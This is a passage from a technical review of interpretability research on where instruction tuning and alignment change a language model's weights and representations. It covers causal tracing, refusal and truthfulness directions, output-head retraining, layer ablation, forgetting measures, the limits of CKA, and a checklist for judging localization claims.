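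There is little evidence on assistant behavior. Nearly all of these experiments measure performance on classification, captioning or mathematics, and several start from a model that is already an assistant. Tomihari's experiment rewards general replies, but it used only one small model that had already undergone SFT. The closest test on a base model is Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules, which adjusted only the output probabilities and performed well below a properly tuned model.

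### Whether full fine-tuning makes the same change

When training only a small set of parameters works, it shows that one can redirect the pretrained network without changing most of its weights. Full fine-tuning may redirect the network in a different way, and a comparison of released models suggests that it often does.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across all layers and across both attention and MLP matrices, but the normalization parameters hardly changed.

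Rounding to bf16 may have hidden some movement in the gains, since neighboring values near 0.5 are 0.0039 apart. But the released model uses the saved gains, which are almost the same before and after DPO, so nearly all of the change in behavior must come from other weights. Training the gains alone can still improve a model on some tasks.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training from the starting model, updating only the weights that full training had changed. For DPO, 94 percent of the weights ended up the same as after full training, and the scores were equal or slightly better. This is much stronger evidence about where full training makes its changes than a good score from training only normalization parameters or added vectors, because it reproduces most of the weights as well as the behavior.

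Wang's Mistral-7B-v0.3 hybrid suggests the same for the parts at either end of the network. It still wrote like a base model, so the changes to the embedding, final normalization and output head were not enough to make an assistant in that pair of models. This result does not show what training those parts alone could achieve.

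## Checking inside the model whether knowledge stayed put

Researchers who swap or freeze layers often run MMLU afterward to check that the model has kept its knowledge. This check is coarse. A steady average can hide some facts lost and others gained, and a lower score doesn't show whether the facts are gone. Looking inside the model can reveal more, but "knowledge stays fixed" has at least three meanings, and each needs its own test. For a fact such as Paris being in France:

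| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The model retrieves the fact at the same layers and the same words in the prompt | Trace the fact in each model and compare the results |
| The model encodes the fact in the same form | Move the activations that carry it from one model into the other |
| The model can still recall the fact | Ask before and after tuning, then try to bring back any lost answers |

A fact could pass the first two tests and still fail the third, if a late layer suppressed the answer.

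### Tracing a fact in both models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du and colleagues located facts in the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used causal tracing, which works on pairs of statements that differ only in their subject:

1. Run the model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and save the residual stream at every layer and token.
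2. Run it on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, replacing the vector at one layer and one token with the saved vector from the true statement. Repeat this for every layer and token.

The prompt asks the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE, after four worked examples. The score for layer $\ell$ and token $i$ is

$$M_i^{\ell} = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

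A high score means the replaced vector carries information the model needs to classify the statement as true. Averaging over many pairs gives a map with one score for each layer and token. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set scores below 0.5 to 0.

The high scores were at the subject, the object and the last token. For Llama, the correlation between the base map and each tuned map was at least 0.979 on all seven datasets. For Mistral, it was at least 0.967 except for the SFT model on negated Spanish translations, where it was −0.08. That model gave TRUE an average probability of 78 percent on false statements, so almost any patch seemed to work.

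Some of this agreement follows from the method. The two statements are identical before the subject, so replacing those vectors changes nothing in any model. Replacing the subject's vector near the input turns "Seattle" into "Paris", and replacing the last token's vector after the last layer always transfers the answer. Two unrelated models would therefore agree to some extent, and the correlation between Llama and Mistral would be a useful baseline. Individual scores also differed by as much as 0.5 between base and tuned models, even where the correlation was above 0.98.

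Causal tracing also finds where the model uses information about a fact, which may not be where its weights store it, because each patched vector also carries the output of earlier layers.

Facts that appear in the tuning data might behave differently, so Du and colleagues also tested 100 facts extracted from the Tulu data used to train the SFT models. The correlations were again about 0.997 or higher, but for this test the researchers averaged the tokens into three groups, which makes high correlations easier to get.

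### Moving facts, truth and refusal between models

To test whether the two models encode facts in the same form, Du and colleagues repeated the patching across models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations usable and also develops new ones. They present these results as heat maps without a success rate, so the size of the asymmetry is unclear. The asymmetry isn't universal, since Prakash and colleagues improved a base model's answers with activations from fine-tuned versions.

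Du and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of whether a statement is true transferred well from the base model to the instruct model. They computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The base model's direction classified statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about as accurately as the instruct model's own, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points on six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base direction also switched the instruct model's answers about as effectively as using its own.

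Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests in the same way, then removed it from the instruct model's activations or added it to them. The table gives the share of replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that opened with a refusal:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
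| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model, and its cosine similarity with the tuned models' directions was very low. The setup may explain some of that difference, because the base model used a plainer template and the researchers took each model's direction from a different token position. The result also varies between models. In Qwen1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 percent, close to the 4 percent reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues still count this as a failed transfer.

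Tuned models also differ from base models in confidence. One candidate explanation was entropy neurons. These neurons in the last MLP make the output probabilities more or less spread out while barely affecting which token ranks first. Du and colleagues used output weights to pick ten in each model, and at least eight of the ten were shared by the base and tuned models in every pair. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could fire more strongly in the tuned model.

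### Retraining only the final token mapping

If alignment only changes style, adjusting how the model converts its final vector into token scores should reproduce most of it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze every layer of a base model and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to its output head $W_b$:

$$\text{scores}(x) = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

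Here $f_b(x)$ is the base model's final vector for the text $x$. The adjusted model learned by distillation to match the chat model's next-token probabilities. Chen and colleagues use "superficial knowledge" to mean whatever $\Delta W$ can capture. Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules also acted after the last layer, but $\Delta W$ can use everything the final vector encodes about the context.

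The table gives scores in percent for the base model, the base model with the new head, and the official tuned model. The share is how much of the tuned model's gain over the base the new head recovered:

| Model | GSM8K: base, new head, tuned | Share of gain | TruthfulQA: base, new head, tuned | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7, 14.0, 23.0 | 53% | 34, 66, 68 | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6, 22.6, 32.4 | 62% | 23, 55, 71 | 67% |
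| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4, 27.7, 44.0 | 25% | 33, 64, 75 | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8, 67.0, 72.3 | 38% | 40, 65, 74 | 74% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score counts replies that are both true and informative. Chen and colleagues' best-known figures, 58 percent for mathematics and 78 percent for TruthfulQA, are shares of the gain in the two Llama models combined, not accuracies. The share for mathematics was much lower in Mistral and Qwen.

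The new head did best on safety. It eliminated toxic replies on ToxiGen in all four models, as official tuning did. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of replies with the worst harm rating fell from 66 to 0 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 80 to 0 percent in Llama-2-13B, matching the chat models. In Mistral it fell from 92 to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for the official version. A refusal may need only a few different words at the start, after which the base model can continue it. The new head brought the base model's probabilities very close to the chat model's for about the first ten tokens, but less close after that.

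A problem about a bakery order shows the new head's effects and limits. The base model added three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new head, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by its quantity, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The head had changed the opening and layout, and the frozen layers did the multiplication once the text led to it.

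"Superficial" describes the location of Chen and colleagues' change better than its content. A full output head for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, enough to learn more than style, and the training questions came from the same four datasets as the test questions. A second experiment makes a purely dataset-specific or model-specific explanation less likely for the Llama models. The researchers used the 7B chat model to train an adjustment that relied only on the base model's top token scores, then applied it to the 13B base model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.6 to 16.8 percent and the TruthfulQA score from 23 to 55. The questions still came from the same datasets, so this experiment doesn't rule out task-specific learning.

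The large gain on TruthfulQA suggests that the base models' final vectors already contained much of what was needed to answer truthfully, though each score comes from only 100 questions. The gain doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes in the output head, and Wang's Mistral hybrid is evidence against that.

### The same critical layers for mathematics

The superficial alignment hypothesis covers capabilities as well as facts. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning changes which layers a model needs for mathematics. They set all the attention and MLP weights to zero in each layer, one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed through that layer unchanged, and measured accuracy. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruct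 model, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

The same layers mattered most in all four versions. These were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by 60 to 80 percent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent. Nepal and colleagues conclude that factual recall has no critical layers, but the NeurIPS abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* claims only that the drops are smaller. Removing the earliest layers made the models incoherent.

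Removing a layer may hurt mathematics so much more than factual recall partly because mathematical answers are longer. If the removal makes each step of a solution fail 10 percent of the time, a one-step answer is still right 90 percent of the time, but a ten-step solution is right only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of the time. The length of the answers can't explain why particular layers stand out.

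The critical layers may also matter more for arithmetic than for reasoning in general. In one example, Qwen without layer 23 set up a reading-speed problem correctly but then calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 made a similar mistake, calculating 20 ÷ 8 as 4.

The finding is good evidence that tuned models still depend on the layers their base models used. It is weaker evidence that those layers do the same thing as before, because Nepal and colleagues disabled each layer instead of restoring its base weights.

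### Counting the answers that tuning loses

Recall is the easiest meaning to test, but averages can conceal a lot. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared answers one question at a time. Forgetting is the share of questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward. The researchers subtract the amount expected from guessing on questions with $k$ options:

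$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\; 0\right)$$

$F$ is the raw share, and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after instruction tuning. With this correction for guessing, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 54.5 percent before tuning and 55.1 percent afterward. This small net change combines a loss of 10.8 percentage points with a gain of 11.4, so the model got wrong about a fifth of what it had previously answered correctly without guessing. In a group labeled knowledge, which covers reading comprehension and counting objects as well as general facts, it lost 20.6 points and gained 10.8.

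These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. The base model saw worked examples in its prompt, while the tuned model had to reason step by step without them. Both models also sampled their answers at random, so two runs of the same model would disagree on some questions. The correction accounts only for blind guessing. Harmon and colleagues also caution that forgetting in this sense may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

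### Apparent and actual forgetting

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tried to distinguish knowledge that was lost from knowledge that was still there but not elicited. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset for ten passes and tested checkpoints on MMLU and ARC along the way. They then briefly trained the checkpoints on ordinary web text, to refamiliarize them with it, and repeated the tests. If the score returned to the base model's level, they counted the earlier drop as pseudo forgetting, meaning the model had kept the knowledge. If the score stayed lower, they counted the drop as actual forgetting.

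For about the first four passes, the restored 7B models matched or beat the base model. After that, their scores stayed below it, even though they predicted web text about as well. Llama-2-13B began to actually forget after about two passes. Harmon and colleagues, however, found that larger models tended to forget less, so the effect of size may depend on the training recipe.

The text used for restoration could have retaught some facts. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing passages the model already found easy to predict, and by using only as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data contains. Giving the base model the same extra training would be a useful control. On the other hand, a longer restoration might have recovered some of the knowledge they counted as lost. The gaps were only a few percentage points on multiple-choice tests.

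The facts in the training data matter as well as the amount of training. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted questions about places by how often the base model completed the fact correctly. They then fine-tuned models on facts from one group at a time and tested them on other facts. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B after 1,920 training examples:

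| How often the base model completed the training facts | Test facts it completed 25–50% of the time | Test facts it completed over 75% of the time | Average over five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.0 | 83.5 | 45.5 |
| 25–50% of the time | 75.6 | 90.7 | 57.5 |
| Over 75% of the time | 68.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 |

After training on facts it didn't know, the model was worse at recalling facts it did know than after training on more familiar facts. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples however familiar the facts were, and with unknown facts it was 8.9 points lower at 1,920 examples than at 240.

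Ye and colleagues also took the parameters that had changed most and reset them to their pretrained values. They could undo up to 90 percent of the parameter updates without hurting performance, and in some cases accuracy improved by more than 10 percent. This supports Harada and colleagues' finding that the largest weight changes are not the most useful. But the experiment can't show whether the tuned weights still contained the lost facts, because restoring the original weights also restores whatever knowledge they held.

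### Which meanings of the claim survive

The best-supported claim is that knowledge stays in the same place, at least for simple facts and for the layers and words where the model uses them. No experiment here shows that the weights storing those facts are unchanged.

The claim that knowledge keeps the same form is only partly right. Tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts, and the base model's truthfulness direction still works in them, but tuning seems to add representations that the base model often can't use. Refusal doesn't fit the claim in most of the models tested, though it is more a behavior than knowledge.

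A tuned model can't always recall what its base model knew. Some lost answers come back after a little training on ordinary text, so often the model still has the knowledge but can't access it. The evidence suggests that some knowledge is actually lost after many passes over the instruction data. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed in a test with news events.

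## Why the measures disagree and how to judge a claim about location

The measures can disagree even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and the input is 1, so the output is $w_2 w_1$. The base model has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$, and the tuned model has $w_1 = 1.3$ and $w_2 = 10.5$. Fine-tuning raised the output by 3.65, from 10 to 13.65.

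| Measure | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Relative change | 30% | 5% |
| Difference in the state just after it | 0.3 | 3.65 |
| Effect of putting the tuned weight into the base model | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Effect of putting the base weight into the tuned model | −3.15 | −0.65 |

The first weight alone produces 3.0 of the increase, and the second alone produces only 0.5. But the second weight moved further, and the state after it differs 12 times as much between the models, so a researcher who subtracted weights or compared representations would pick the second weight.

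The remaining 0.15 is an interaction, 0.3 × 0.5, which appears only when both weights change. The last two rows of the table add up to 3.5 and 3.8 instead of 3.65 because transplants into the base model leave the interaction out of both effects, while transplants into the tuned model include it in both.

### Weight change multiplied by sensitivity

The first weight matters more because the network multiplies its change by 10. For a network with many weights $\theta_i$ and some output $y$, such as the score of a refusal token, the effect of a small change is approximately

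$$\Delta y \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Each derivative is the output's sensitivity to one weight. In the example, the sensitivities are 10 and 1, which gives effects of 3.0 and 0.5. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it leaves out the interaction.

For a whole matrix $W$, the sum can also be written as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta y \approx \|\nabla_W\, y\|_F \;\|\Delta W\|_F \;\cos\phi$$

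A weight norm measures only the middle factor. It does not account for how sensitive the output is to the matrix, or for $\phi$, the angle between the actual change and the change that would raise the output fastest. For a random change to a matrix with 16.8 million weights, $\cos\phi$ is typically about 0.0002 in magnitude. Drift unrelated to a behavior can therefore add a lot to the norm while barely affecting the behavior.

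Relative change ranks the two weights correctly only because the example is a pure product, where raising either factor by 10 percent has the same effect. Modules in a transformer, however, add their outputs to the residual stream. If one term in a sum grows from 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 10 to 11, the first has doubled but raises the sum by 0.01, while the second has grown by 10 percent and raises it by 1.

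The formula works best for small changes. Sun and colleagues used this approximation to rank neurons quickly, but the ranking missed many of the top neurons in their larger models. Altaf's random noise is a more extreme case. Its first-order effects average out to zero, so the collapse in GSM8K accuracy probably came from higher-order terms.

### Even weight changes, uneven effects

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model. Each run started from the same SFT checkpoint and applied reinforcement learning on competitive programming with a different reward. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser rewards counted only tests with short inputs, so a slow brute-force program could still succeed. On hard problems, models trained with loose rewards more often ran out of time or memory,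 while models trained with strict rewards more often gave wrong answers.

The researchers then subtracted the weights of a loosely rewarded model from those of a strictly rewarded one. If the squared change were spread evenly, each layer would account for 1.56 percent of it. Counting from 0, layers 2 to 63 were all close to that figure, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Only layers 0 and 1 were clearly below. The changes within each layer were also spread out, as the ten strongest directions accounted for only 10 to 19 percent of the squared change.

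To find which layers produced the difference in behavior, they joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, and also swapped blocks from the middle. They did this in both directions:

| Layers | Share of the network | Share of the behavioral shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | Almost none |
| 16–47 | 50% | All of it, or slightly more |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | About half |
| 48–63 | 25% | Almost none |

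Layers 24 to 31 hold roughly an eighth of the squared weight change but account for about half of the shift. Nearly half of the squared change is in outer layers that hardly affect this behavior.

The middle layers could matter more because the output is more sensitive to them, or because their weights moved in a more useful direction. Multiplying the weight changes by gradients would help distinguish these explanations. Some of the change spread evenly across layers may also be noise, since two runs with the same reward would end with different weights. Measuring the difference between two such runs would show how much of the change is noise.

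This experiment shows that a flat weight profile is compatible with a concentrated effect. It locates a difference between two tuned models, so it doesn't show where a base model becomes an assistant. Higher-order terms seem fairly small here, since averaging the two models' weights produced intermediate behavior, and moving past either model by half the distance between them continued the trend with little change in the share of problems solved.

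### Differences that began in an earlier layer

In the two-weight example, the state after the second weight differs by 3.65, but 3.0 of that comes from the change to the first weight alone. Similarity scores for late layers likewise include differences carried over from earlier layers.

Activation patching can also identify the wrong location. Replacing the base model's state after the second weight with the tuned model's state transfers the whole difference of 3.65, but it would transfer any difference in full even if the second weight had never changed. Sun and colleagues developed weight patching because a module in a real network can seem critical when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules.

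Some disagreements arise because the two measures capture different things. This may explain the mismatch that Li, Sen and colleagues found between the layers that changed most and the layers a task depended on. Their importance score resembles the first-order formula, but it compares a normal input with a masked one using only the fine-tuned model. It therefore identifies the parts that model uses, including those that fine-tuning did not change.

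It does this reasonably well. Disrupting the highest-scoring connections hurt performance much more than disrupting the same number of random ones. But the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the changes were unimportant.

Interactions make it harder to assign credit to any one layer. The interaction in the example is only 0.15, but in the four-cell test on instruction-tuned models, tuned late layers had a much larger effect after tuned early layers than after base ones. A claim that a layer contributes 40 percent of a behavior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the other layers were base or tuned.

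### Prompts, behaviors and checkpoints

Changing the prompt can greatly alter representations without changing the weights. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran 17 tuned models on 100 questions, with and without each of 20 short system prompts. They measured the share of layers where the CKA between the two runs was below 0.95. Averaged across prompts, that share was 3.6 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 64.2 percent in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 68.8 percent in OLMo-2-7B.

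For comparison, SFT lowered CKA to about 0.94 only at the last layer of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The studies used different models and computed CKA over different sets of vectors, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if a base model is given plain text and a tuned model is given a chat template, the template could easily cause more of the difference between them than their weights do.

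In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, instructions to adopt a persona pushed CKA below the threshold in 50.3 percent of layers, compared with 7.3 percent for safety instructions. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but don't deeply act on them. CKA can't establish this, because a safety instruction could add the same refusal direction to every activation without changing CKA.

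The result of the four-cell test can also depend on the prompts. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, a model with extra training on biomedical text had an interaction of 0.018 logits on general prompts and 0.283 on biomedical ones. Both are small, but the link this training had created between the early and late layers showed up only on the biomedical prompts.

The behavior a researcher measures can determine whether a location appears. Zheng and colleagues' hybrids solved between 32.8 and 37.4 percent of the hard problems, whichever layers they were built from, so a researcher who recorded only success rates might have concluded that no block mattered.

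The choice of checkpoint matters too. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues' models behaved almost alike under all six rewards. By step 3,600, they differed in how they traded program speed against correctness. Subtracting weights at step 400 would have produced a profile of weight differences when there was hardly any difference in behavior to explain.

### Where an edit works and where information is stored

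In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They first applied a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original MLP outputs in five neighboring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

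They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in that answer's probability by the largest increase possible. If tracing locates the weights worth editing, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained |
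|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was near zero.

ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 percent may reflect the poor results at the last layer. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 points.

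The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that editing a different layer can override what the usual layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, not where an intervention works best. Their evidence comes from short factual sentences and older models, so it may not apply to assistant behavior.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, a property closer to alignment. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a classifier on each head's activations to separate true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and added a "truthful" direction to their outputs. Editing these heads worked much better than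 editing 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

They then replaced the added directions with edits trained on preference data to favor truthful answers, learning a separate edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched that result when each was edited on its own, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

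In the original experiment, editing the selected heads worked better than editing random heads, which served as the control. That control was misleading because the simple edit was far from the best available, particularly at the random heads. A fair comparison has to use an edit close to the best available for each location.

The selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. These heads may have a special connection to the model's judgments about truth, but controlling its replies didn't require them.

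### What CKA misses and what it exaggerates

CKA measures the similarity of two sets of vectors with a kind of cosine, which falls very slowly from 1 as the sets begin to differ. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order effects of a small change cancel exactly, so the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change. Halving the change reduces the drop to about a quarter. CKA is therefore poor at detecting the small differences that fine-tuning often produces.

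It can also miss larger losses. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy of a sentiment classifier by then |
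|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier, trained on the layer's activations, started at 80 percent accuracy, and guessing would give 50. Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors to best fit the other and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA compares the directions along which the two sets correlate best. It detected the deletion earliest, but changing the random starting point could affect it more than a large difference in depth. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the deletion test on an image classifier, where an average of 99 percent of the components had to be removed before CKA detected the deletion.

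How much this matters depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maximums of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo 2 7B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two components can hold 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, so CKA mostly compares those components. This may partly explain why system prompts seemed to affect so few layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and so many in OLMo 2.

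CKA can also report a large change that has no effect on the output. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single point far enough away can bring the score close to zero while all the other points stay put. For a typical point, the limit is about

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions they vary along. With 1,000 texts and $d = 25$, one extreme text could lower CKA to about 0.005. If the next layer's weights don't respond to the direction in which that point moved, the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

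*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function with a CKA that approaches zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have low CKA without changing their predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward low CKA, so a low score between a base model and its tuned version is more likely to reflect a real difference, but a behavioral test is still needed to confirm it.

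### Matching the measure to the claim

Each procedure gives useful evidence about one question, and most of the errors come from using it to answer another.

| Measure | Question it answers | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weight change | How far did these weights move? | Treating distance as importance |
| CKA or cosine similarity | How differently do the models represent the same text at this depth? | Blaming a layer for differences it inherited |
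| Logit lens or tuned lens | What would the model predict from this layer's state? | Treating the place where an answer becomes readable as the place that produced it |
| Tuned layers put into the base model | Are these weight changes enough? | Ignoring changes that need tuned layers elsewhere |
| Base layers put into the tuned model | Does the behavior need these weight changes? | Assuming the removed layers produced it alone |
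| Cross-model activation patching | Does the state at this point carry the difference? | Crediting a module that only passes on an earlier signal |
| Disabling a component | Does the tuned model use this part? | Assuming that fine-tuning changed it |
| Training only some layers | Can these layers learn the behavior? | Assuming that ordinary training uses them |
| Weight change times gradient | Which small changes should affect this output most? | Trusting it when changes are large or interact |

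A claim about location is easier to trust if it passes these checks:

1. **Checkpoints:** It names both models and every training stage between them.
2. **Behavior:** The two models differ on the measured behavior by clearly more than sampling error. Otherwise there is nothing to locate.
3. **Input:** Both models read the same text, and the result holds with and without the chat template.
4. **Size:** The comparison accounts for how many weights each part has, and it reports the norm or threshold used.
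5. **Controls:** The chosen part beats several random parts of the same size, with the edit or learning rate optimized separately for each. For weight changes, a fine-tune on ordinary text is a useful baseline.
6. **Direction:** The researchers swapped parts both ways and checked that the hybrids still worked as language models. Patching a model's own activations back into itself should change nothing, a test that *Same Targets, Different Computation* reports passing exactly.
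7. **Scope:** The conclusion covers only the models, behaviors and training methods tested. "Restoring layers 16 to 47 removes this behavior in this model" is a claim that an experiment can support. "Alignment is in the middle layers" needs the same result across many behaviors and model families.
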